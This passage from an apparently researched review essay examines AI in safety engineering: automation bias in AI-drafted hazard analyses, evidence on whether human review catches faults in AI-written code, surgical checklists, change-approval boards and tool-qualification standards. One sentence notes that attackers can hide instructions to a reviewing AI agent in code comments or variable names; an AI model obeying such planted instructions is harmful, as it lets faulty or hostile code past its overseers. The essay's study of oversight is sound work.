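The formula for separate analyses has a different flaw. With one analyst and full time, it gives 84%, less than the 85% the analyst finds alone. That can't be right, because the final list includes everything found by either the analyst or the AI. The allowance for shared blind spots is inconsistent with the assumed 85%. Without the allowance, the result would be 95%. The human-first formula has no such allowance, so its two-point lead over separate analyses is not evidence that having the analyst go first works better.

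Siddique also calculates how good the AI must be before reviewing its draft does as well as a human alone, and gets 74%. With the same values, the published formula gives 84%. This mistake understates Siddique's case, because it makes reviewing look safe with a weaker AI than the formula supports.

The ranking depends on the AI being weaker than the engineer. If the AI found 95% of issues and nothing else changed, engineers who reviewed its draft would find about 95%, while those who went first would find only 92%. AI models have improved quickly, so a fixed rule based on these figures could soon be wrong.

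The remaining gap, between reviewing a draft and working separately, appears in every column, but it follows from the assumption that an engineer who has seen the draft keeps only 17% of their ability to find what is missing. Most of that loss comes from the attention factor, which by itself lowers the result from 89% to 72% in Siddique's step-by-step calculation. With full time, reviewing would match the human's 85% if the engineer kept about 67% of that ability. Whether seeing the AI's answer first is harmful therefore depends on how much of it engineers actually keep, which experiments could measure.

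### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to accept wrong entries or overlook missing ones. The competence shadow concerns the missing entries. Wrong entries are at least on the page, where a careful reviewer may catch them.

Siddique bases the four mechanisms on experiments from other fields. The largest, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, was a field experiment with 758 consultants. Those who used AI did 19 percentage points worse on work beyond the AI's abilities. Siddique calls this direct evidence that the way people and AI work together decides whether AI helps, but it is better evidence that the task matters. The experiment compared people who had AI with people who did not, so it can't show whether the consultants would have done better by writing down their own answers first.

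Green and Chen's work is more directly relevant to whether reviewers should see the AI's answer first. They found that an algorithm's recommendation pulls people's judgements towards it even when it is only advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make people think before they accept a suggestion, such as committing to an answer before seeing the AI's. These significantly reduced over-reliance on the AI. This is the best support Siddique cites for having reviewers answer first, but the participants were not engineers looking for hazards. They also made short decisions with a few options, whereas a hazard analysis requires the reviewer to think of something that is not on the list.

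Parasuraman and Manzey's review attributes automation bias to how attention works, not to carelessness. If they are right, reminding validators to be careful will probably help less than changing when they see the AI's answer.

Studies of AI in hazard analysis have mostly measured the quality of the AI's output. Siddique reports that Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a language model's responses, and that Charalampidou and colleagues found that about half of the unsafe actions listed by ChatGPT needed an expert's correction. Qi and colleagues tested four leading models on a method for the process industries and judged only 19% to 37% of the scenarios valid. Newer models would presumably do better, but none of these figures can replace Siddique's 65%. They measure how much of the AI's list was good, whereas Siddique's model requires the share of real hazards that the AI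 listed. If there were 100 real hazards and the AI listed only three, all correct, it would score 100% on the first measure and 3% on the second.

Hospital double-checks are a closer parallel to reviewing a draft, because the second nurse usually hears the first nurse's answer. However, too few nurses checked independently to show whether independent checking works better.

The evidence on order is therefore indirect. Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers analyse hazards under each of the four arrangements while researchers record how they divide their effort and which findings they keep. Until someone does this with current models, the case for having engineers work before they see the AI's answer rests on a plausible mechanism and results from other kinds of decision. Working first also risks little, since an engineer who spends an hour on a list before opening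 the AI's version loses at most that hour.

### Keeping both lists

Siddique points out that two hazard tables may look identical even if one reflects careful human analysis and the other consists of AI suggestions that nobody questioned. Siddique recommends that assessors ask which arrangement the team used for each activity, whether the AI was good enough for that activity, and where each hazard came from. A team can easily answer the last question if it saves a dated copy of its own hazard list before anyone opens the AI's.

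With separate lists, a team can also estimate how many hazards are still missing. Regnell and colleagues describe a technique called capture-recapture, which bases the estimate on the overlap between reviewers' findings. Suppose a nurse and an engineer together list 17 real hazards for the pump, the AI lists 13, and 11 appear on both lists. The simplest estimate of the total is 17 × 13 ÷ 11, or about 20. Together the lists contain 19 different hazards, so roughly one is probably still missing.

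This estimate works only if neither side has seen the other's list, because copying increases the overlap and makes the search look more complete than it is. Shared blind spots have the same effect. If an engineer and an AI both assume an adult patient, their lists may agree almost perfectly and the search will look complete, so the neonatal nurse should help write the human list.

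## Does human review of AI-written code catch faults?

After its outages, Amazon required more human review of changes to important systems. How much this helps depends on what reviewers catch in AI-written code that tests and automatic checks would miss. Reviewers object to a good deal of AI-written code, and some of their objections surely concern real faults. But the main studies compare changes, teams or periods that differ in many other ways, so they can't show how many faults human review stops from reaching users.

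### Code review before AI

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, traces code review to the inspections that Fagan introduced at IBM in 1976, which had six stages: planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. These inspections could take up to 3% of a project's total effort. Most teams now use a much lighter form, in which one or two colleagues read a pull request and comment when they have time.

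Researchers at Microsoft found that the lighter form of review caught fewer faults than developers hoped. Monperrus reports that Bacchelli and Bird found developers wanted review mainly to catch defects, but most comments dealt with style, small improvements and questions about intent. Czerwonka and colleagues concluded in 2015 that code reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. They thought review was more useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain.

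A well-known study of several open-source projects by McIntosh and colleagues found that the parts of a program that developers had reviewed more thoroughly tended to have fewer defects after release. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis on the original data for Qt, a software toolkit, and then on Google's Chrome browser. Statistical models that ignored review explained the defects at least as well as models that included it.

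The measures were correlated. A large, busy part of a program has many changes, reviewers, authors and defects, so the apparent effect of review depended on which measures the researchers kept in the model. Krutauz and colleagues then mapped how the measures depended on one another and found no direct link between review and later defects. For example, changes without discussion tended to be in files that already had a history of defects.

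The Chrome analysis weakens the evidence for review but doesn't show that review is useless. Chrome requires a review of every change, so the analysis could only compare more thorough reviews with less thorough ones. Developers may also review the most difficult code most carefully, which would hide some of the benefit.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged per month within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

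By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Some of this increase may have had other causes, so He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. By this stricter method, AI raised output to about 1.5 times its previous level.

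Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The table gives the shares that He et al. report. Its last two columns convert these shares into counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025 and assuming that the initial shares held then.

| Pull requests with | Initial share | Final share | Initial count | Final count |
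|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| A review with a human comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | about 50% | about 50% | 50 | 155 |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no human reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. This suggests that reviewers were reading less closely, since otherwise the number of reviews with comments should have grown about as fast as the number of changes, unless the code had become much better. An approval without comment can still follow a careful reading that found no problems.

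Reviewers did not approve AI-written changes more readily than others. After He and colleagues adjusted for size, author and month, AI-written changes made after the target took effect were about as likely as others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. The lighter review therefore affected the company's code in general.

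### What the revert figures leave out

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly over the same period. If thinner review had let through many more bad changes, that share should have risen. He and colleagues see the fall as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out a slower one.

Reverts mainly capture faults that someone notices quickly and can easily undo, unlike the infusion pump's late alarm or the bug behind Microsoft's email outage. Engineers also often fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. At He and colleagues' company, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times. The researchers did not have the company's list of reported bugs, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code.

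The researchers found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers did not know which files each change touched, so they could not match bug fixes to the changes that might have introduced the bugs.

The number of faults can also rise while their share of changes falls. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, and the harm to users depends on the number of faults, not their share. In the paper, AI-written pull requests were also 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. A revert is itself a pull request that undoes earlier work, so this figure means that developers used the AI label less often on reverts. It does not show how often anyone had to undo AI-written code.

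More importantly, the changes that went without human review were not chosen at random. Engineers probably skipped review for the changes that looked safest, and late in the study the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. AI reviewers also became common and the models improved during the same months.

Suppose engineers have to revert 2% of unreviewed changes and 1% of reviewed ones. If 11% of changes go without review, they revert 1.11% of all changes. If 32% do, they revert 1.32%. But if better models and AI reviewers also cut the underlying fault rate by about a sixth, the overall share would stay at about 1.11%. The steady revert share is therefore consistent both with human review having no effect and with it halving the risk.

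### What happens before the merge

Tran, Lewis and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, had more information about what happens to a change before it merges. They studied 3.52 million changes made between April 2025 and April 2026 at a large company whose tools record which parts of the code an AI system wrote. Their detailed comparisons cover C++, a language common in software that has to run fast.

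| Measure | AI-written changes relative to human-written ones |
|---|---|
| Blocking comments, which the author must resolve before merging | 1.92 times |
| All review comments | 1.39 times |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times |
| Build failures | about 1.3 times |
| Reverts | about 0.9 times |

Tran and colleagues conclude that automatic checks and human reviewers catch the fatal errors before or during release. The figures fit this conclusion, since AI-written code had more problems before the merge and slightly fewer afterwards. The extra blocking comments are the best sign here that reviewers find things in AI-written code that need changing.

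However, these comparisons don't adjust for differences between the changes. The median AI-written change was 89 lines long, and the median human-written one was 33. Longer changes get more comments whoever wrote them, and the AI-written code may well have received fewer comments per line. It also contained a larger share of new code, which may be less likely to break existing functions straight away. The company's changes normally go through both automatic checks and human review, so the comparisons can't separate the effects of the two.

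The study also found that, over the year, computing time grew about 5% more and memory use about 8% more for functions written largely by AI than for mostly human-written ones. Reviewers had approved the code responsible, and hardly anyone reverts a working program because it is slightly wasteful.

Tests catch many faults before a reviewer could see them. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, examined a 21,000-line program for which Anthropic's Claude wrote all the code and tests. In 14.3% of the cases in which Claude generated code, its tests caught an error before it committed the code. A human reviewer was not needed to catch those errors. But the figure excludes errors that the tests missed, which are the ones a company would want a reviewer to find.

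Leith also checked what Claude told its user and found that its explanations of how existing code worked were accurate 91.1% of the time, and its proposals for fixing a design 79.4% of the time. Reviewers who ask an agent to explain an unfamiliar change will usually get a correct answer, but not reliably enough for them to approve a risky change based on it.

### How closely people still read

Reviewers themselves report that they are reading less carefully. In November 2026, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, published interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590 at a large multinational software company. They asked which problems had become more or less common since AI began writing code:

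| Problem | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |

Thirty-five percent of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way almost everyone viewed their email. The team noticed only after the change had merged.

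On the positive side, about 71% of respondents said their reviews now focused more on matters such as design and intent, which automatic tests are bad at judging. But the survey measured what developers believe about their reviews, not what the reviews catch. Only 9% of those invited gave usable answers, and people with strong feelings about code review were probably more likely to reply.

Records from open-source projects also suggest that people read code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares public AI projects from 224 organisations in early 2024 and in the nine months to June 2026. Human comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Meanwhile, the median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code. Very roughly,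 reviewers wrote as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code.

The share of changes that got any human review held up better, staying near 80% for changes without detectable AI use. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with AI use, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors probably explain it. The review rate fell below 30% for the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, though such accounts had a rate of only about 50% even before coding agents arrived.

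In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that human review of agents' work had become more common in their sample of public projects. More than half of the agent-written changes merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. Open-source maintainers had apparently become more cautious, whereas the company with the output target was reviewing a smaller share of its changes.

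Agarwal and colleagues show that agent-written code gets either more or less independent review than human-written code, depending on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer. That developer was the only person who examined the code in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The corresponding figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. The developer is a poor choice of reviewer for faults in the request, having written or accepted it, but may be an excellent one for the agent's coding slips.

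### Can AI reviewers fill the gap?

At some companies, AI reviewers now read far more changes than people do, but there is little evidence on what the AI reviewers catch. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) looked at 3,109 pull requests in public projects with AI-written code. Of the pull requests where only people had commented, 68.4% were merged, compared with 45.2% of those where only code-review agents had commented.

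The researchers then took the 98 agent-reviewed pull requests that had closed without merging and searched the comments for words connected with serious problems, such as crashes and security holes. In 60% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments contained such words, and the researchers counted the rest as noise. They advise companies to use review agents alongside human reviewers, not instead of them.

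Merge rate is a poor measure of review, though the advice may still be good. A reviewer who rightly stops a bad change lowers the merge rate, and a pull request with no human comments may be one that no maintainer wanted. The researchers also did not analyse the comments on agent-reviewed changes that merged, so they can't tell whether noisy comments made abandonment more likely.

Among the developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed, 82% had used AI to review code, and 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% thought it had harmed it. But those who had used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with reviews than those who had not, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to turn to AI for help. Respondents rated other remedies as most useful, such as more organisational support for review and authors checking their own changes properly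 before asking a colleague to look.

### Faros and the tripling of incidents

Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, reports a much steeper decline in quality than the academic studies do. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* uses two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. As teams moved from low to high AI use, bugs per developer rose by 54%, incidents per merged pull request rose by 242.7%, and 31% more pull requests merged without review.

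Faros compared each team's two quarters with the least AI use to its two quarters with the most. AI use has risen almost everywhere, so for most teams this probably compares an earlier period with a later one. Staff cuts, customer growth and stricter recording of incidents would all look like effects of AI. Faros describes no comparison group of teams whose AI use stayed the same. It also reported only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, which leaves out any that stayed flat.

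The reported 243% rise in incidents per pull request is hard to reconcile with Faros's other figures. Another Faros text, *AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash*, reports that monthly incidents rose 57.9%, and the main report says that merged pull requests per developer rose 16.2%. For a team of constant size, incidents per pull request should then have risen by about 36% (1.579 ÷ 1.162 = 1.36). The figures may come from different sets of teams, or a few teams that started with almost no incidents may dominate the average.

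Faros also describes the number inconsistently. *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* says the probability of an incident for each merged change has more than tripled. *The Acceleration Whiplash* corrects this, saying the figure is a ratio rather than a probability because one pull request can be linked to several incidents. It adds that not every incident comes from the latest merge.

Faros could still be right that AI-written code is causing more incidents in live systems, since incidents can rise while the share of code that is reverted stays steady, as it does elsewhere. Even a reliable estimate of that rise would not show how many of the incidents a human reviewer would have prevented.

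### The case for ending mandatory review

Organisations have adopted opposite policies on human review of AI-written code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating-system project require human review of every pull request.

Monperrus argues that coding agents should replace mandatory human review for routine changes. An agent can read the whole file, its history, the tests and the documentation, whereas a human reviewer usually sees only the changed lines. The agent can also correct a fault and rerun the tests without waiting for anybody. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and that time becomes harder to justify as agents find more of the faults.

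Monperrus argues that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. The code looks tidy, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too long, so reviewers approve code they don't understand. The company ends up with a backlog of reviews and a false sense of safety.

Under Monperrus's proposal, people would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. They would also handle changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen, and any that the agents flag as uncertain. The pump's new alarm limit would count as both high-risk and regulated, so a person would still review it. But someone would first have to recognise it as an exception, and raising a single number can look routine.

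The figures from He and colleagues support Monperrus's description of overloaded reviewers. But they are evidence against hurried review, which a company could address by giving reviewers more time or merging fewer changes. The claim that agents review as well as people has weaker support. Monperrus relies partly on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix problems that have already been described, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has described. Monperrus also cites studies of AI review from 2022 and 2023, which may understate what current agents can do because of their age, but which did not measure how many faults reached users.

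Monperrus accepts that AI agents can share blind spots, and suggests requiring several agents, based on different models, to agree before a change merges. This is stricter than a majority vote if one objection is enough to block a change. It still fails when all the agents miss the same fault, and in a study Monperrus co-wrote, different agents' programs often failed together. An attacker can also hide instructions to a reviewing agent in a comment or a variable name. Monperrus concedes that there is no complete defence against this and that human reviewers don't have the problem.

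Human reviewers have blind spots, and reading the agent's summary first may give them the agent's blind spots too. Human review should be judged by how many faults a person finds after the tests and AI reviewers have finished. Even a good reviewer might find few faults at that stage, and the review could still be valuable if the person misses most faults.

Accountability is harder to hand over to an agent. If an automatically approved change injures someone, the injured person and the courts will look for whoever decided to release it. Monperrus replies that ethical questions belong in the requirements and in monitoring after release, and that agents can pass doubtful cases to people. A company could name an engineer to answer for each change without requiring them to read it, but this would shift the blame in the way Kroll and colleagues warn about.

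Engineers may also stop understanding their own systems. Those who have not read the code will struggle to repair it when an agent can't, or to tell when an agent's explanation is wrong. Monperrus proposes on-demand explanations, mentoring and pair programming. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% agreed that reviews now feel less like opportunities for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Respondents were more divided on whether review had become less useful for understanding the code as a whole, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing.

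Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They propose comprehension audits, in which an independent expert picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, any release that depends on the work has to wait. Auditors can check a random sample of the work. If a quarter of a team's work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷).

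The proposal is aimed at companies that build the most advanced AI models, and nobody has tried it yet. It is useful here because it distinguishes understanding from reading every line. A team could pass the audit even if it left routine review to agents, and could fail if it silently approved every change.

### A trial that could settle it

A large software company could measure what human review adds by assigning it at random. All changes would first go through the usual tests and AI review. Routine changes that passed would then merge at once, get an ordinary human review, or go to a reviewer with time set aside, who would read the request and the code before seeing the agent's summary. Comparing the last two groups would show whether reviewers miss faults because they are rushed and primed by the summary or because the faults are too hard to see. High-risk changes would always get one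 of the two kinds of human review.

The company should wait until the author has submitted a change before randomly assigning it to be reviewed or to skip review, because authors may take more or less care if they know whether a colleague will look. It would also need to keep each reviewer's workload steady. Otherwise, reviewers would have more time for each remaining change, which would make ordinary review look better than it is.

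The main result should be the number of faults that engineers trace to each change over at least six months, weighted by the harm each fault causes. The count should include faults fixed without a revert, and the engineers tracing them should not know which kind of review the change had. The company should also record reviewers' hours and delays, and test a month later whether the engineer responsible for the change can explain it.

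Such a trial is feasible. Suppose that 1% of changes without human review lead to a traceable fault, and that review halves this rate. A company would need about 4,700 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could fill both groups in about six weeks. If review prevented only a fifth of the faults, each group would need about 35,000 changes, and filling both would take ten months. Changes by the same developer tend to have similar outcomes, so the trial would need somewhat more changes than these estimates.

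The company could answer a narrower question faster by planting known faults in some changes, keeping those that the tests and the AI reviewer miss, and counting how many a human reviewer catches before anyone merges the code. If reviewers caught 30% of 200 such faults, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. Some of the planted faults should be mistakes in the request, like the pump's limit of 600 mmHg.

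## Does following a defined process reduce failures?

Human review is one step in a longer procedure, which usually also covers how engineers request, test and release a change. Procedures can prevent harm, but the best evidence comes from surgery, where the main studies disagree. In software, companies that send changes to an outside board for approval deliver more slowly and have no fewer failures. How well a rule works depends on the work people do to follow it, but companies mostly measure the paperwork.

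### How a procedure could prevent a failure

A written step can remind people of something they know but would forget on a busy day, and make them pause before an action that is hard to undo. It also leaves a record, so a colleague can see from an empty box that someone left out a step.

If the infusion pump's manufacturer had used a change form that required the lowest flow rate any patient uses and the measured alarm delay at that rate, the product manager could not have completed it without a test. The test would have shown a delay of 36 minutes. But whoever wrote the form would have had to know that low flow rates matter. Procedures are mostly based on lessons from earlier failures, so they offer little protection against a hazard nobody has thought of.

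### The surgical checklist

In 2008, the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgery. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation, allergies, antibiotics and a count of instruments.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) did the same for 101 hospitals after the province made checklists mandatory.

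| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, and the odds of death there could have been anywhere from 20% lower to 3% higher. The eight hospitals had only about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after it, so the true reduction could have been anywhere from about 17% to 65%. Both studies are just about compatible with a checklist that prevents a little under a fifth of deaths.

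### Adherence, study design or starting level?

Poor adherence could explain much of the gap. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but such reports can greatly overstate compliance. At an American children's hospital, Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations for which the records showed full compliance with the part of the checklist due before the first cut. On average, the teams carried out about four of the 13 items in that part.

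If using a checklist properly cut deaths by 47%, as in the eight hospitals, and merely ticking it off did nothing, Ontario's 9% fall in the odds of death would mean that staff used the checklist properly in about one operation in five. A Utrecht study by van Klei and colleagues (2012) seems to support this explanation. The odds of death for patients with a fully completed checklist were less than half those for patients treated before the checklist was introduced, while patients with a partly completed one did no better than before. However, staff are more likely to skip items in an emergency, and a patient who dies during the operation never reaches the last part of the list, so some checklists were incomplete because the patient was already in danger or had died.

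The design of the first study probably exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and the staff knew researchers were watching. Only 57% of patients received all six tracked safety steps, up from 34%. If the additional 23% of patients had been at average risk and none of them had died, deaths would have fallen by about 23%, but they fell by 47%. The rest of the fall must have come from patients who received some extra steps, better teamwork, other changes at the hospitals, or chance.

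Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a stronger test in two Norwegian hospitals, where five surgical specialties adopted the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that drop could have been due to chance.

Hospitals that already gave antibiotics on time and counted their instruments also had less to gain from a checklist that reminded them to. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was below the rate the eight hospitals reached with it. Among those eight, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four poorer hospitals, but only from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four richer ones.

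The Norwegian trial is strong evidence that checklists can help, but the Ontario results are equally strong evidence that mandating them won't halve deaths. All three explanations probably contribute, though the studies don't show how much each one matters. A software company that requires its engineers to fill in a checklist for every AI-written change should expect a result closer to Ontario's, especially if its tests are already good.

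### Approval boards and colleagues

Many large companies require a change advisory board to approve important software changes. Its members are managers and specialists from outside the team that wrote the change. The best-known evidence on these boards comes from DORA, a research programme now run by Google that surveys software professionals about how they work and how often their releases fail.

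Using surveys from 2014 to 2017, Forsgren, Humble and Kim found that teams that needed outside approval took longer to deliver changes, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures, but their change failure rate was no lower. Their 2018 book *Accelerate* calls such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*).

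DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends approval by a colleague while the work is under way, supported by automated tests and monitoring. This meets the common legal requirement that nobody approves their own change. DORA also found that teams perform better when they clearly understand the approval process, even if it is traditional.

DORA's explanation is that slow approval makes teams save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. Part of the added risk is arithmetic. If each change has a 1% chance of causing a fault, a release with one change fails 1% of the time, and a release with 20 fails about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). The same number of faults reaches users either way, but when a large release fails, engineers have to search 20 changes for the cause.

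These surveys can't rule out that boards prevent some failures. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* argues against boards, but mentions that companies sometimes set them up after a series of failed releases. If so, boards are more common where software is already fragile, and a useful board could appear to have no effect. Forrester's *The New Change Management* describes separate research in which sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, did not correlate with the change failure rate. But companies that Forrester judged to have effective change management had much better availability.

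DORA's evidence against approval boards is also stronger than its evidence for review by colleagues. Review by a colleague is faster, which may be its main advantage here, since nobody has reliably measured how many faults it keeps from reaching users.

The finding is no reason for the pump's manufacturer to avoid asking a neonatal nurse. The nurse is also an outsider but knows something the team doesn't, whereas a board of IT managers that meets every two weeks would probably know less about the change than its author.

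DORA warns companies against responding to failures with heavier approvals. Amazon's 90-day reset relied on a second reviewer and automatic checks, which is closer to what DORA recommends than an approval board would be, though the reset may look like a heavier approval process.

### AI use and unstable releases

DORA has studied AI in its main survey since 2024. Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026) reports that in the 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI use was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput (how quickly and how often teams deliver changes) and a 7.2% fall in stability. In 2025, greater AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with less stable releases.

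The 2025 DORA survey had nearly 5,000 respondents (Harvey and DeBellis, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, 2025). Its central estimate, quoted in RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025), compares two people with the same traits, environment and processes. The one who uses AI more would report better code and higher throughput, but also more unstable releases. DORA measures these differences in standard deviations, and its lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the improvement was not huge.

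These are correlations between survey answers. People who use more AI may work on newer, less settled products, or for companies in a greater hurry. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) asked respondents to estimate the percentage of changes that had degraded the service and needed repair. About 38% put it above 16%, and 17% put it at 4% or less. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* uses 4% as the industry benchmark, but DX sells tools for measuring engineering work and may define or count failures differently. Because DORA's percentages are estimates, a company shouldn't compare its own records with them.

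DORA describes AI as an amplifier that helps well-organised teams and makes the problems of others worse. Harvey (2025) summarises the finding in *DORA 2025* as more throughput, but often less stability if a team lacks a solid foundation. Sev (2026) writes in a newsletter summary, *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, that small batches and strong version control protect teams against instability. Version control stores earlier versions of the code, so engineers can go back to one that worked. But the benefits Sev lists for small batches are less friction and better product performance, not fewer failures. Teams with these habits may also have better engineers or simpler products.

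DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) tells companies to expect a temporary drop in productivity and a period of instability when they adopt AI. Engineers have to learn the tools and spend time checking their output, which DORA calls the verification tax. Testing and change approval must also handle more code. DORA expects automated testing and frequent merging of small changes to help teams recover.

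The 2026 report takes its finding that AI is associated with instability from the 2025 research, so it is not a second confirmation. It adds estimates of the cost, which its authors call "a high-uncertainty estimate meant to spark a conversation", according to InfoQ (2026). DORA says that nobody can predict how deep the drop will be or how long it will last, so a manager could dismiss almost any rise in failures as part of the learning period. To avoid this, a company could decide before adopting a tool what rise it will tolerate and for how many months.

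### How much confidence does a tool need?

Safety standards had rules for software tools long before AI agents. ISO 26262, the car standard, asks whether a faulty tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one (tool impact). It then asks how likely the company is to prevent or notice the tool's mistake (error detection). The answers determine the tool confidence level:

| Could the tool introduce or miss an error? | Chance of preventing or noticing its mistake | Tool confidence level |
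|---|---|---|
| No | Any | 1 |
| Yes | High | 1 |
| Yes | Medium | 2 |
| Yes | Low | 3 |

A tool at level 1 needs no qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for the job). At levels 2 and 3, the company must qualify the tool, for example by testing it or examining how its maker developed it. The recommended methods are stronger for car systems whose failure would be more dangerous.

An AI agent that writes braking software can introduce errors, but the company could still rate it level 1 if later tests and reviews would almost certainly catch them. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable tool, though the rating then depends entirely on those checks. If the same model also wrote the tests, or reviewers approve changes without reading them, the chance of catching a mistake is not high and level 1 is the wrong rating.

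Qualification is the harder route for an AI model because it applies to a particular version and use of a tool, and the supplier of an online model may replace that version within months. The standard DO-330 sets out a similar system for airliner software. Tan explains that the amount of evidence required depends on what the tool could do to the software and how critical that software is.

Standards bodies are also writing AI-specific rules. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, into requirements, with guidance and worked examples. It was still a draft in 2025. The 2024 report covers AI used to develop a safety function as well as AI inside one, so its subject includes coding agents. In aviation, Tan lists the standard ED-324/ARP6983 as a draft in October 2026, with a target date of 31 December. It covers machine learning built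 into aircraft equipment rather than agents that write ordinary code.

### An assurance rule for each piece of work

Tan's October 2026 framework assigns a rule to each unit of work, instead of asking whether a company should trust AI in general. The unit's record states the requirement, how the team will accept the result, what happens if it is rejected, and what evidence the rule depends on. There are five types of rule:

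| Type | Who or what decides | What the rule guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A | An automatic check accepts or rejects the AI's work | Accepted work meets the written specification, if the check is sound |
| B | A score accepts the AI's work above a threshold set from a labelled sample | A limited error rate for similar work by the same version of the model |
| C | A named person accepts the AI's draft, or does the work with AI advice | Somebody with authority made the decision |
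| D | An established tool does the work without AI | The tool's existing evidence still applies |
| E | People do the work without AI | No AI output enters the result |

Type B suits frequent, similar tasks. To show an error rate below 1%, the team needs 299 accepted results without an error, and it must repeat this after a significant change to the model.

Tan used type A for the program that defines the shape of the wing spar. Before the run, Tan wrote down the dimensions the shape had to meet and built an automatic check to measure them. The check first had to give the right answer in 32 trial cases, some of which used deliberately damaged versions of a good program. The AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, saw neither the check's code nor the good program.

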